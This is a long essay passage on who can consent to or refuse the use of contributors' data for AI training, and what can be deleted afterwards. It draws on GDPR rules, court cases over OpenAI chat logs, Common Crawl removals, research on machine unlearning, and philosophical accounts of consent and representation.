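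Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, uses a licence to control access to its recordings of Māori speakers. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read sentences aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It used them to build speech recognition. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept of guardianship, Te Hiku is the data's guardian, not its owner. Anyone who wants access has to ask, and any benefit should return to the community the data came from. Te Hiku turned down an American company that offered to pay for recordings by the hour.

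Te Hiku's licence can't bind somebody who gets Māori speech elsewhere. When OpenAI released its speech recognition system Whisper in 2022, the accompanying paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio among the training data. Te Hiku objected publicly, but its licence applied only to recordings it had supplied, just as the photographer's refusal covers only her own website.

Looking after an archive also doesn't make Te Hiku the representative of every Māori speaker. Māori belong to many iwi, or tribes, with their own dialects and institutions, and many speakers live far from any of them. A woman in Sydney might want her phone to understand te reo and be happy to record herself for any company that will make that possible. Her cousin in the far north might fear that the same company will sell the language back to the people it took it from. Both have a serious interest, because the cousin has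 to live with any product the woman contributes to, and the woman's phone still won't understand her properly if the cousin can stop her from contributing.

Something similar has already divided speakers of Lakota in the United States. A non-profit, the Lakota Language Consortium, recorded elders over many years and claimed copyright in teaching materials based on their speech. Some elders had taken part willingly. In 2022, the council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe banished the organisation from the reservation. Because it was elected, the council had a better claim to decide than the consortium. But the tribe is only one of several whose members speak Lakota, and its vote couldn't show what an elder who had since died would have wanted.

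CARE gives peoples the authority to control data but doesn't set out how they should reach a decision. That is probably wise, because a procedure imposed from outside would take away part of the authority it was meant to protect. However, it leaves developers with the awkward task of finding out who may speak for whom. They can at least separate permission for a set of recordings from permission for a language, since the speakers and the guardian they chose can give the first, while there may be nobody who can give the second.

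### Associations that sue for data subjects

Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court on her behalf. The organisation must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. It can claim compensation for her only if national law allows it. The arrangement resembles a collecting society's mandate in that she chooses whether to take part.

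Article 80(2) also lets EU countries allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer association could sue Meta in this way, without naming anyone whose rights Meta had violated. This was important for people who don't know that a company is using their data, since they can't authorise anyone to complain. The consumer association that tried to stop Meta's AI training in Cologne didn't need users' authorisation either. Had it won, the order would also have protected people who didn't know about the training or didn't mind it.

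Another EU law, the Representative Actions Directive, has applied since June 2023. It lets approved organisations seek court orders and compensation for consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. They don't need individual consumers' permission to seek an order. For compensation, each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live outside the country where the case is brought must always opt in expressly. The directive protects people only as consumers, so an employee whose firm trains a model on her messages would normally have to rely on Article 80 of the GDPR or her union.

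England has no general equivalent of Article 80(2), and its courts are strict about representative claims, as Getty's photographers found. Andrew Prismall tried to sue Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had passed on for an app that detects kidney injuries. To represent them all, he could rely only on facts true of every patient. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in December 2024 because those facts alone did not give every patient a realistic claim. A patient whose file contained an HIV diagnosis would have had a stronger case alone, but she would have had to pay for it herself and discuss the diagnosis in court.

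## Deletion: what can still be removed after training, and at whose request

Someone who objects after training can only ask for deletion. She can target the published post, copies of it in datasets, the trained model, or the answers a chatbot gives. Who can demand deletion depends on the target.

| What to delete | Who can demand it | Effect on models already trained |
|---|---|---|
| The original post | Its author, if the platform allows it; the copyright owner; sometimes the person it describes | None |
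| Copies in datasets | The copyright owner, if the copying was unlawful; the data subject, if the keeper can find her data | None, though later models may not learn from the post |
| The trained model | A court or regulator; the data subject, if the weights contain her personal data | The developer has to retrain, alter or withdraw the model |
| The model's answers | The data subject; the copyright owner, if the answers reproduce the work | The weights stay the same, but a filter blocks some answers |

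Even authors can't always delete their own posts, as Stack Overflow's users found. Getting copies of a work destroyed may also leave the model unchanged. Under the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the book files it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but it didn't have to change or withdraw any model.

### Erasure under Article 17

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a data subject demand that a controller erase her personal data, but only on certain grounds. For example, the controller may no longer need the data, she may have withdrawn the consent the controller relied on, or the controller may have used the data unlawfully.

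A developer that scraped a person's posts probably relies on legitimate interests, so she has no consent to withdraw. To have them deleted, she has to show that the scraping was unlawful or win an objection under Article 21 of the GDPR. The developer can also refuse if it can't tell which data are hers. Article 17 also has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, for research that erasure would seriously impair, and for data needed for a legal claim.

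A controller that erases data it has shared must tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Some public datasets allow anonymous downloads, so their maintainers may not know whom to tell.

### Whether a model contains personal data

Article 17 applies to a model only if its weights contain personal data. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that they don't. A language model splits text into fragments, often shorter than a word, and its weights record how these fragments tend to go together. On this view, the weights hold no information about any particular person. Storing a model therefore doesn't count as processing personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, but people can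 still ask for an AI system's inputs and outputs to be corrected or deleted.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that people's rights over their data extend to the trained model, because models memorise some of their training data. If a chatbot can recite a woman's address from that data, the address must be in the model in some form, and her rights apply to it there.

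The form of storage seems a weak reason to deny that a model contains personal data. A compressed list of patients is plainly personal data, even though the file contains no readable sentences either. The comparison is imperfect because unpacking the file restores the whole list, whereas a model reproduces only some of what it learned and may also produce a made-up address for someone who wasn't in its training data.

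The EDPB took a middle position in December 2024, leaving regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. GRIP's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* explains that a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people behind the training data or extract their data with queries. A strict approach also affects companies that use somebody else's model. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that they would have to check whether the model reveals personal data and whether its developer trained it lawfully, which would take considerable effort.

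If the training broke the law, regulators can order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The board's opinion also mentions erasing the model. A data subject can complain to the regulator, but she can't choose which measure it orders.

Later guidance and rulings have not settled the dispute. In 2025 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, advised developers whose models contain personal data to consider retraining them when people ask for erasure, perhaps at intervals so that one run covers many requests. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts effective filters on the model's answers. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, ran a public consultation on the subject until 31 August 2025, according to its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal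 data in AI models*.

That September, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient that can't identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a model might contain personal data for its developer, which still has the training set, but not for a company that only runs it. Two months later, the Munich court ruled that lyrics memorised in weights are copies. That case concerned copyright in well-known songs, but the ruling is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's account of what weights contain.

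### Unlearning, step by step

The surest way to remove an entry's influence is to train the model again from the beginning without it. For a leading model this can cost many millions of dollars, far too much for a single request. Unlearning aims for the same result at a lower price:

unlearn(old model, deleted data) ≈ train(all data − deleted data)

Training involves some randomness, such as the order of the texts, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Researchers therefore compare the unlearned model's behavior, rather than its weights, with that of a model retrained without the removed texts. They don't expect unlearning to remove every fact those texts contained. If a newspaper withdraws its articles about an election, a retrained model will still name the winner correctly, because other newspapers reported the result.

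Most cheaper methods are approximate. A typical one works like this:

1. The developer gathers the passages to forget, including any duplicates it can find.
2. It runs training in reverse on them, adjusting the weights to make the right next word slightly less likely.
3. It mixes in ordinary training on other texts, because otherwise the model soon writes nonsense.
4. It tests whether the model can still complete the deleted passages or answer questions about them.

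A model can pass these tests without having lost the material, as Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They applied several unlearning methods to models trained on news articles or Harry Potter books. They then compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, as people routinely do to run a model on a smaller computer. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

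The likely cause is that these methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging anything else. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.4137 to 0.4102 and compression rounds both to 0.4, the change disappears.

Leaving material out before training works much better than removing it afterward. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text about biological threats out of the data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The filtering didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The researchers filtered out a subject rather than one person's writing, so the experiment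 doesn't show how well a developer could find and filter everything by a particular author.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web can likewise quote a page its model never learned from, so a person who wants her address kept out of its answers also has to get the page taken down or blocked.

Output filters act only on a model's answers. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained about answers that falsely described him as guilty in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. The filter stopped the falsehood quickly, which unlearning might not have done. But it also blocked harmless answers about anyone else called Brian Hood, and whatever the model had learned stayed in its weights. If a developer publishes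 a model's weights, users can run the model without the filter.

### One person's posts and a publisher's archive

Suppose a forum user has written 4,000 comments of about 100 words each, and a developer has trained a model on ten trillion words:

400,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 1 part in 25 million

If the developer retrains without her comments, their absence will almost certainly change the model less than repeating the training on the same data would. She can't check from outside whether the developer has honored her request. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied tests for whether a model has learned from a given text, using many comparison models to make the tests as strong as possible. In practical settings, the tests scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

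Deletion may still matter a great deal to her. If one of the comments contains her phone number and other sites have copied it many times, the model may well have memorised it, and then anyone can check whether the model still produces the number.

An institution can withdraw enough material to change what a model can do. Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the open web with models trained without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The models performed almost equally well on general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made them worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

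These were small models, but the pattern is plausible for larger ones. Many websites repeat the same general facts, while a few publishers hold most of the detailed medical literature. The size of an archive therefore matters less than whether a developer can find a substitute. Losing 300 hours of recordings would make little difference to an English speech system, but Te Hiku's 300 hours could be a large part of what a Māori one learns from. Even a medical publisher can affect only the next model unless it gets the developer to retrain the current one.

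### Who can start a removal

#### Programmers and The Stack

The Stack is a collection of openly licensed software that BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released in 2022. A programmer can enter her username from the code-sharing site GitHub into an online tool, see which of her repositories (project folders) the dataset contains, and ask BigCode to withdraw them. BigCode leaves them out of the next version. People who download The Stack agree to switch to the latest usable version, which is meant to remove the withdrawn code from their copies too.

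BigCode lets a programmer remove her code from its training dataset without a lawyer or a reason, even though the licences on the code already allow wide reuse. Few other routes give an individual this much control. But a removal doesn't change StarCoder, the model BigCode trained on an earlier version of the dataset. Removal also depends on who holds the GitHub account, so a programmer who fixed a bug in someone else's repository can't withdraw it, and a company controls the code its employees keep under the company's account.

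#### Publishers and Common Crawl

Common Crawl's archive is far more important to AI developers. Tobitt (2026) notes in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the New York Times put the archive's share of the training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at 60%. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received, partly because many users of its data didn't know about them. Most of the listed requests are from publishers and other website owners. A single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites.

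In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that articles from the New York Times and Danish publishers were still in Common Crawl's archive, although it had agreed to remove them. Common Crawl's director denied misleading anyone. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) explains that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools.

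By this account, developers can still download files containing the old articles. An archive has good reasons to keep its records unchanged, since researchers need to know they are working from the same data. But the articles a publisher asked to have removed are still there, and a search that returns "no captures" could easily lead the publisher to believe they are gone. Skrenta says the search tool was never meant to confirm removals.

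Publishers have since put more pressure on Common Crawl. News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* lists removal from the repository among its demands, along with terms that would prohibit AI uses. In June 2026 another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt reports that the group alleged Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said after long delays that technical costs prevented it. Even if the publishers get their content removed, developers can keep the copies they have already downloaded unless a court orders otherwise.

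#### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can get more deleted than programmers or publishers can. In 2021 it finalised an order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them, and it had used some users' photos to develop face recognition. The order required it to delete the retained photos and destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, a similar settlement required the diet company WW to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

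A contributor can report a company to the FTC, but she can't demand an investigation, choose the remedy or bring her own case under the same statute. The FTC acts because a company deceived people or broke the law, so it can't help a photographer who merely dislikes an honest developer. A deletion order also destroys the model for everyone, including users who were happy to contribute. The FTC might be much more reluctant to order the deletion of a chatbot with a billion users than of a photo app.

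### The chats OpenAI had to keep

When ChatGPT users delete their conversations, OpenAI normally removes them from its systems within 30 days, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). In 2025 a court suspended these deletions for most users because of a lawsuit they were not part of.

The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI over its training and ChatGPT's answers, and they wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, the magistrate judge, Wang (2025), refused "wholesale preservation" of the logs in January, but on 13 May ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to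 infer that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use of OpenAI's API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their data. A large company using ChatGPT Enterprise could therefore still have its conversations deleted, but someone who had discussed her divorce on a free account could not.

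Two outsiders tried to object. Jason Bramble filed a motion for the company Spark Innovations on 19 May, and the judge rejected it because a company needs a lawyer. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user without a lawyer, filed his own motion on 6 June, claiming a privacy interest in his chats and a right to have them deleted on schedule.

Judge Wang refused Hunt's request on 20 June in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Wang found that Hunt had not attached a document setting out his claim and was too late, because the parties had already discussed the deletions in a letter filed in February. More fundamentally, Wang considered his privacy a "collateral" issue in a copyright case. The preservation order was meant to show whether the deleted logs differed from the ones OpenAI kept, and it did not give the newspapers anyone's chats.

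These are ordinary reasons for keeping strangers out of a lawsuit, and a court could hardly hear millions of users separately. But few users could have known in February that a letter in a copyright case affected their chats. Wang also saw no suggestion that OpenAI couldn't argue the point itself. OpenAI fought the order, and its interests happened to match Hunt's because the logs might help its opponents. If OpenAI had preferred to keep the chats, no one in the case would have argued for deleting them.

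The order ended by agreement when the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, many of them news sites. Lightcap says that only a small legal and security team can access the stored data, which dates from April to September 2025, and that OpenAI can use it only to meet legal obligations.

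In a separate dispute, Stein ruled in January 2026 that OpenAI must hand over 20 million chat logs, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI has said the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so it predates the preservation order. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes the objection that users had "no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure". Stein considered their privacy interests weaker than those of people secretly recorded on the phone, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. He relied on the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and limits on who may see the logs, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*.

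In July 2026 the newspapers in the main case asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The October agreement set no date for destroying the stored chats, so OpenAI may still have a conversation that an American user deleted in June 2025.

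## Can an institution's permission count as the contributor's consent?

Because developers can remove so little from a model after training, a great deal depends on the permission they had beforehand. That permission often came from a publisher, platform or employer. To treat it as settling the matter for the contributor too, a developer needs an argument along these lines:

1. Training on a contribution is legitimate towards the contributor if she consented to it.
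2. Permission from a party with legal authority over the contribution counts as her consent.
3. The institution had that authority and gave permission.

It follows that the training is legitimate towards the contributor, meaning that she in particular has no good ground for complaint.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The third premise depends on law and fact. Wiley's contracts may well let it license its authors' books, but a platform has no authority over a stranger's photograph that a user uploaded. The other two premises are philosophical. If either is false, training may still be legitimate, but for some reason other than consent.

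### Whether consent is necessary, and whether it is enough

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. In *Murky Consent*, the privacy scholar Solove (2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". But a dinner party on the public pavement needs no homeowner's consent, because homeowners have no exclusive right to use the pavement. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979) defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act.

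Some people argue that anyone may learn from a published novel, so the novelist has nothing to consent to. Judge Alsup took a similar view in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

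Chhabria identifies a real harm, but a new bakery doesn't need an old one's consent to open, even if the competition ruins the old one. A better reply is that much training material was never published the way a novel is. Hospital records, workplace messages and support group posts all had a limited audience. The view that learning wrongs nobody may be right about novels but not apply to these.

Others accept that consent is necessary but deny that it is enough. Simmons's example is a promise to help a friend commit murder, which is genuine but creates no obligation. Unfair terms are a harder case. John Rawls argued that consent to clearly unjust institutions doesn't bind anyone, because such institutions are a kind of extortion. Simmons replies that an institution can be unjust without having forced this particular person to agree. By that reasoning, an Etsy seller with several other good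 places to sell can validly consent to bad terms, but one whose whole income depends on Etsy may not have agreed freely.

Solove would go further and have the law disregard most consent to data use if the deal is bad for the person or creates unreasonable risks for society. But the first premise is only about legitimacy towards the contributor. An actor who agrees to let a company clone his voice may have no complaint about the cloning, but his consent has no bearing on any complaint from a grandmother whom a fraudster later deceives with the cloned voice. With that limit, the premise seems acceptable if the consent is valid.

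### Whose consent meets the conditions

The second premise is much weaker. Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people can withdraw it for future processing. Taylor & Francis's deal with Microsoft seems to meet these standards if the publisher is the one consenting, because it knew what it was licensing, negotiated without pressure and agreed to particular uses. The author who learned of the deal by word of mouth two months later had not known about the licence, taken part in the negotiation or agreed to those uses.

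Even an author who studied every word of her publishing contract in 2009 could not have learned from it that a company would one day train a language model on her book. This weakens the argument that she consented to the deal when she signed the contract, even though authors probably read their contracts more carefully than most people read online terms. Solove cites research in which only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement.

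The publishing contract is also far from specific. It can last for the whole term of copyright, and its licensing clause may cover uses that nobody has invented yet. For comparison, American law once required a video service to get a customer's consent each time it disclosed what she had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed a single consent to cover every video for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran, as Solove reports, objected even to this, arguing that people would reveal films they would have kept private if asked about each one.

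Whether the author signed voluntarily depends on her alternatives. A famous novelist can strike out a clause, while a young academic who needs a book to keep her job probably can't. Neither can easily withdraw permission once training has finished. Developers have real technical reasons for this, but there are some grounds for suspicion when they cite them. Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues argue in *The Hypocrisy of Data Governance* that technology companies boast to advertisers about their control over data, then call such control difficult or impossible when somebody tries to hold them accountable.

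Little everyday consent meets these demanding conditions. Solove thinks most consent to data use is a fiction, including the kind people give by clicking a button. He doesn't want to abolish it, because then the state would have to decide everything for people. He proposes treating it as "murky consent", a weak licence that comes with four duties. Companies would have to obtain it in a way that suits the risk, respect reasonable expectations, put people's interests before their own, and avoid unreasonable risks. In one of his examples, a company that added AI training to a privacy notice would not get even murky consent if people had no reason to expect that use.

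Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, has more faith in contract law. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), an American appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of everything on the page and behind its links. Courts that reason this way can separate general agreement to a contract from agreement to a particular term. Elvy also objects to letting companies use weaker forms of consent for low-risk uses, because it isn't clear which uses are low-risk. For an old contract that never mentions AI, however, the two approaches lead to the same conclusion. The author's signature is real evidence that she agreed to publication but very poor evidence that she agreed to training.

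### Selling a work and choosing a representative

The best reply is that people often consent through others. If a client authorises her lawyer to settle a case, the lawyer's signature binds her even if she never sees the final wording. Simmons accepts this if she has authorised the lawyer to act for her on the matter. He therefore denies that a country's founders could consent to its government for their descendants, who had authorised nobody.

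But selling something is different from appointing an agent. Suppose a painter sells a canvas to a collector, who lends it to an exhibition that an oil company sponsors. The painter may have no complaint, since she gave up control of the canvas for money. But it would be strange to say that she had consented to the sponsorship, because the collector was using his own right to lend the picture and wasn't acting on her behalf.

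A publisher that owns a book's copyright is in much the same position as the collector. It can point out that the author agreed to transfer the copyright, including the power to license the book. People can also agree to a procedure without knowing what it will produce. In the social contract theories that Simmons discusses, the founders of a state unanimously agree to accept whatever government the majority chooses, and that choice binds the dissenters.

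This reply may show that the author can't stop the licence, but it doesn't show that she agreed to the training, because she can agree to let someone else decide without agreeing to what they decide. A novelist who takes a large sum for all rights in every medium yet to be invented has knowingly accepted a gamble. Her publisher can fairly say that she sold it the right to decide about AI, but it would mislead people if it said that she was in favour of the training.

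#### What a representative owes

A publisher might claim to represent its authors as well as being an owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. One concerns how a representative got her formal position and whether the people she represents can hold her to account. Another concerns whether she acts in their interests.

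A publishing contract can give a publisher formal authority to consent for an author, but the author usually has little power to hold the publisher accountable. Members of a collecting society can vote at its annual assembly, although not always equally, while an unhappy author can only take her next book elsewhere. Jane Mansbridge distinguishes between punishing representatives and making them explain themselves, and thinks punishment matters less if people choose a representative who already shares their aims. That might fit an author who picks a press because of its policy on AI, but not one who chose Routledge in 2009 for its list in her subject.

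The claim to act in authors' interests resembles an old argument about political representation. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, describes Edmund Burke's view that Birmingham, which elected no members of Parliament, was still represented there through Bristol, because both were trading cities and Bristol's members spoke for the trading interest. A publisher could likewise say that it shares its authors' interest in selling books. This argument works reasonably well for the price of a licence, since both want it to be high. It fails for an author who doesn't want any model to learn from her work, because the publisher doesn't share that interest. Jeremy Bentham mocked such reasoning by imagining a Moroccan sultan who tells his people that they have given "virtual consent" to all their laws, because he made the laws as their virtual representative.

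Representatives also describe the people they speak for. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for someone from portraying her as having a certain character or certain wishes. A Routledge editor portrayed authors in this way when replying to Janet Salmons, defending AI licensing by saying that it helps authors' ideas make the fullest contribution. The description may have fit many authors, but Salmons rejected it. On both the paper's account and Pitkin's, representatives should respond to the people they represent, which is hard to do without asking them.

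### What silence can mean

If nobody asks a contributor for consent, a developer may still try to infer it from her silence. Actual consent can be express, as when an author signs a form, or tacit, as when she consents by staying silent. Hypothetical consent is a prediction that she would have agreed if asked.

Simmons thinks tacit consent is real and common. In his example, a chairman proposes moving the next board meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. If the members say nothing, they have agreed. But silence counts as consent only if five conditions are met. The table applies them to Johns Hopkins University Press's notice offering its authors an opt-out, and to an ordinary web page that states no refusal.

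| Condition | Johns Hopkins's notice | A public web page |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that consent is at issue | Yes, if she read the notice | Often not |
| She has a reasonable period to object and knows how | Yes, if she read it in time | No set period, and many contributors don't know how |
| She knows when it will be too late | Yes, the end of August 2025 | No |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, by signing an addendum | Mainly for whoever runs the site |
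| Objecting would not be extremely harmful to her | Probably, despite the warning that her work "may suffer" | Usually, though blocking Google's bots may cost a site its readers |

An author who read the notice, understood it and did nothing may therefore have tacitly consented. But the press couldn't tell from an author's silence whether she had opened its message, whereas the chairman can see that everyone in the room is awake. The silence of most people whose words appear on the open web does not meet the first condition.

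Two later philosophers view tacit consent more favorably. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which further evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent. Both write about citizens and governments, and their ideas are less convincing when applied to AI training. A citizen can still rebut a presumption about her views next year, but by then a model will already have learned from a contributor's work. People can also hardly dissent from a use they have never heard of, and where they have heard of it, as on Stack Overflow, some have actively dissented.

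Hypothetical consent needs evidence about what people want, which the figures on website defaults and AudioSparx's opt-out don't provide. A good survey might, but even if it found that nine out of ten authors would agree, the publisher still wouldn't have permission from any of them, and it would expect to be wrong about one in ten if it assumed they all agreed. Simmons also separates consenting from having a favourable attitude. A novelist can enjoy using a chatbot every day without giving anyone the right to train on her novels.

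Predictions about what people would accept are more useful for ruling out uses of data. Solove suggests imagining that people could give meaningful consent and asking what they would agree to. If hardly any patients would let a developer use their psychiatric notes to train an advertising system, a hospital shouldn't rely on a clause that technically allows it.

### Refusing for somebody else

An institution that refuses AI training on its contributors' behalf may know no more about their wishes than one that permits it. Shoptet didn't ask its shopkeepers, and the English doctors who objected to Foresight didn't ask 57 million patients. It still seems odd to require as much authority from Shoptet or the doctors as from a publisher that sells a licence.

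Part of the reason is that consent, as Simmons defines it, gives someone a new right, so whoever gives it must be entitled to do so. A refusal ordinarily gives nobody a new right. If a neighbour tells a stranger to keep out of Anna's garden while she is away, the stranger loses nothing, because he had no right to enter anyway.

An institution's refusal takes nothing away from the developer under an opt-in rule, because training already requires permission. Under an opt-out rule, the law allows the training unless someone validly refuses, so a valid refusal stops the developer from doing something it otherwise could. The refusal may also exclude a contributor who wanted to take part, or cost an author a fee that no developer will offer again.

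Even so, a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken permission, as with website defaults. A proxy therefore needs less authority to refuse than to permit, especially when it is refusing only until people can decide for themselves. This justification weakens with time, because a platform that has blocked training for five years without ever asking its users is doing more than protecting their chance to decide.

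### Five contributors

#### A forum answer from 2012

A programmer who posted an answer on Stack Overflow in 2012 accepted the site's terms and its Creative Commons licence, so she herself expressly consented to very broad reuse by strangers, including commercial reuse. In that respect, the case for training is stronger here than with most publishers.

The Creative Commons licence requires credit, however, and a model trained on thousands of answers may never name her. She also had no reason in 2012 to expect a system that could answer her readers' questions without sending them to the site. The company's later deal with OpenAI is no further evidence of what she wanted. Even if answers are shared work, as the company argues, other users' stake in her answers does not amount to her consent. She consented to reuse, but whether that included training remains murky in Solove's sense.

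#### A salaried journalist's article

A newspaper pays a reporter a salary and owns what she writes. When it licenses its archive to an AI developer, it uses a right she knowingly gave up. Newspapers have long sold articles to agencies and databases, so she could expect the paper to resell her work in some form.

A newspaper may well act legitimately towards a journalist when it licenses her articles to an AI developer, but that legitimacy comes from her employment contract, and she may have voted against the deal in her union. If the developer's product then leads the newspaper to dismiss her, she can reasonably complain that her salary never reflected that risk. That complaint is about the terms of her employment, and asking her permission for each article wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

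#### A paper whose co-authors disagree

Three researchers write a paper together. One wants AI systems to learn from it, one has told the publisher that she objects, and the third hasn't replied. The publisher owns the copyright and licenses the paper.

Under the second premise, the publisher's permission counts as the consent of all three, including the one who has just said no. That can't be right, because she refused, even if the contract binds her. If the publisher's legal authority doesn't amount to consent in her case, it is hard to see why it should for the silent colleague, whose views are unknown.

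If the researchers had kept their copyright, they would still have to decide whose answer to follow. In the United States, one joint owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence without the others and share the proceeds with them. In the United Kingdom, all of them must agree. A majority vote would be fair if they had accepted it before they knew what they would be voting on. Without such an agreement, two colleagues who outvote the third don't speak for her, and neither does the publisher.

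#### A dead author's letters

A poet dies in 1990, leaving hundreds of private letters. A library keeps the physical letters, and her nephew inherits the copyright, which in Europe lasts until the end of 2060. In 2026 he licenses the letters for AI training.

Only something a dead contributor did while alive could count as her consent. If she appointed a literary executor and told him to let scholars and publishers use everything, his permission comes closer to being hers than in any of the other cases. A nephew whom the law selected as her nearest relative was neither chosen nor instructed by her. He can say what he thinks she would have wanted, but he has a financial interest because he keeps the money.

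Even a chosen executor may go against the author's wishes. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod published them. Many readers are grateful, but that isn't evidence that Kafka agreed. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can wrong the dead. The people the poet gossiped about in her letters may still be alive, and neither she nor her nephew could consent for them.

#### A person in someone else's post

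A man writes on a public forum that his sister drank so much she lost her job. The forum licenses its posts to a developer. He has accepted the forum's terms, and he might be happy to help train a model that supports the families of alcoholics.

His sister is also a contributor, because the model learns from her behaviour. She never authorised her brother to decide for her, so he couldn't give the forum her permission, and the forum couldn't sell it. The third premise fails along with the second, because legal authority over a post doesn't include authority over everyone the post describes.

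*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes the two protections that privacy law has mostly relied on for 40 years. Informed consent is meant to let individuals choose how their data is handled, and anonymisation is meant to make privacy concerns irrelevant by separating data from identifiable people. Both have inherent limits, which apply in the sister's case. The developer can't ask for her consent because it doesn't know who she is. Removing names would protect her from strangers, but her family could still recognise the story, and she may object to its use even if nobody recognises it.

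### Grounds other than consent

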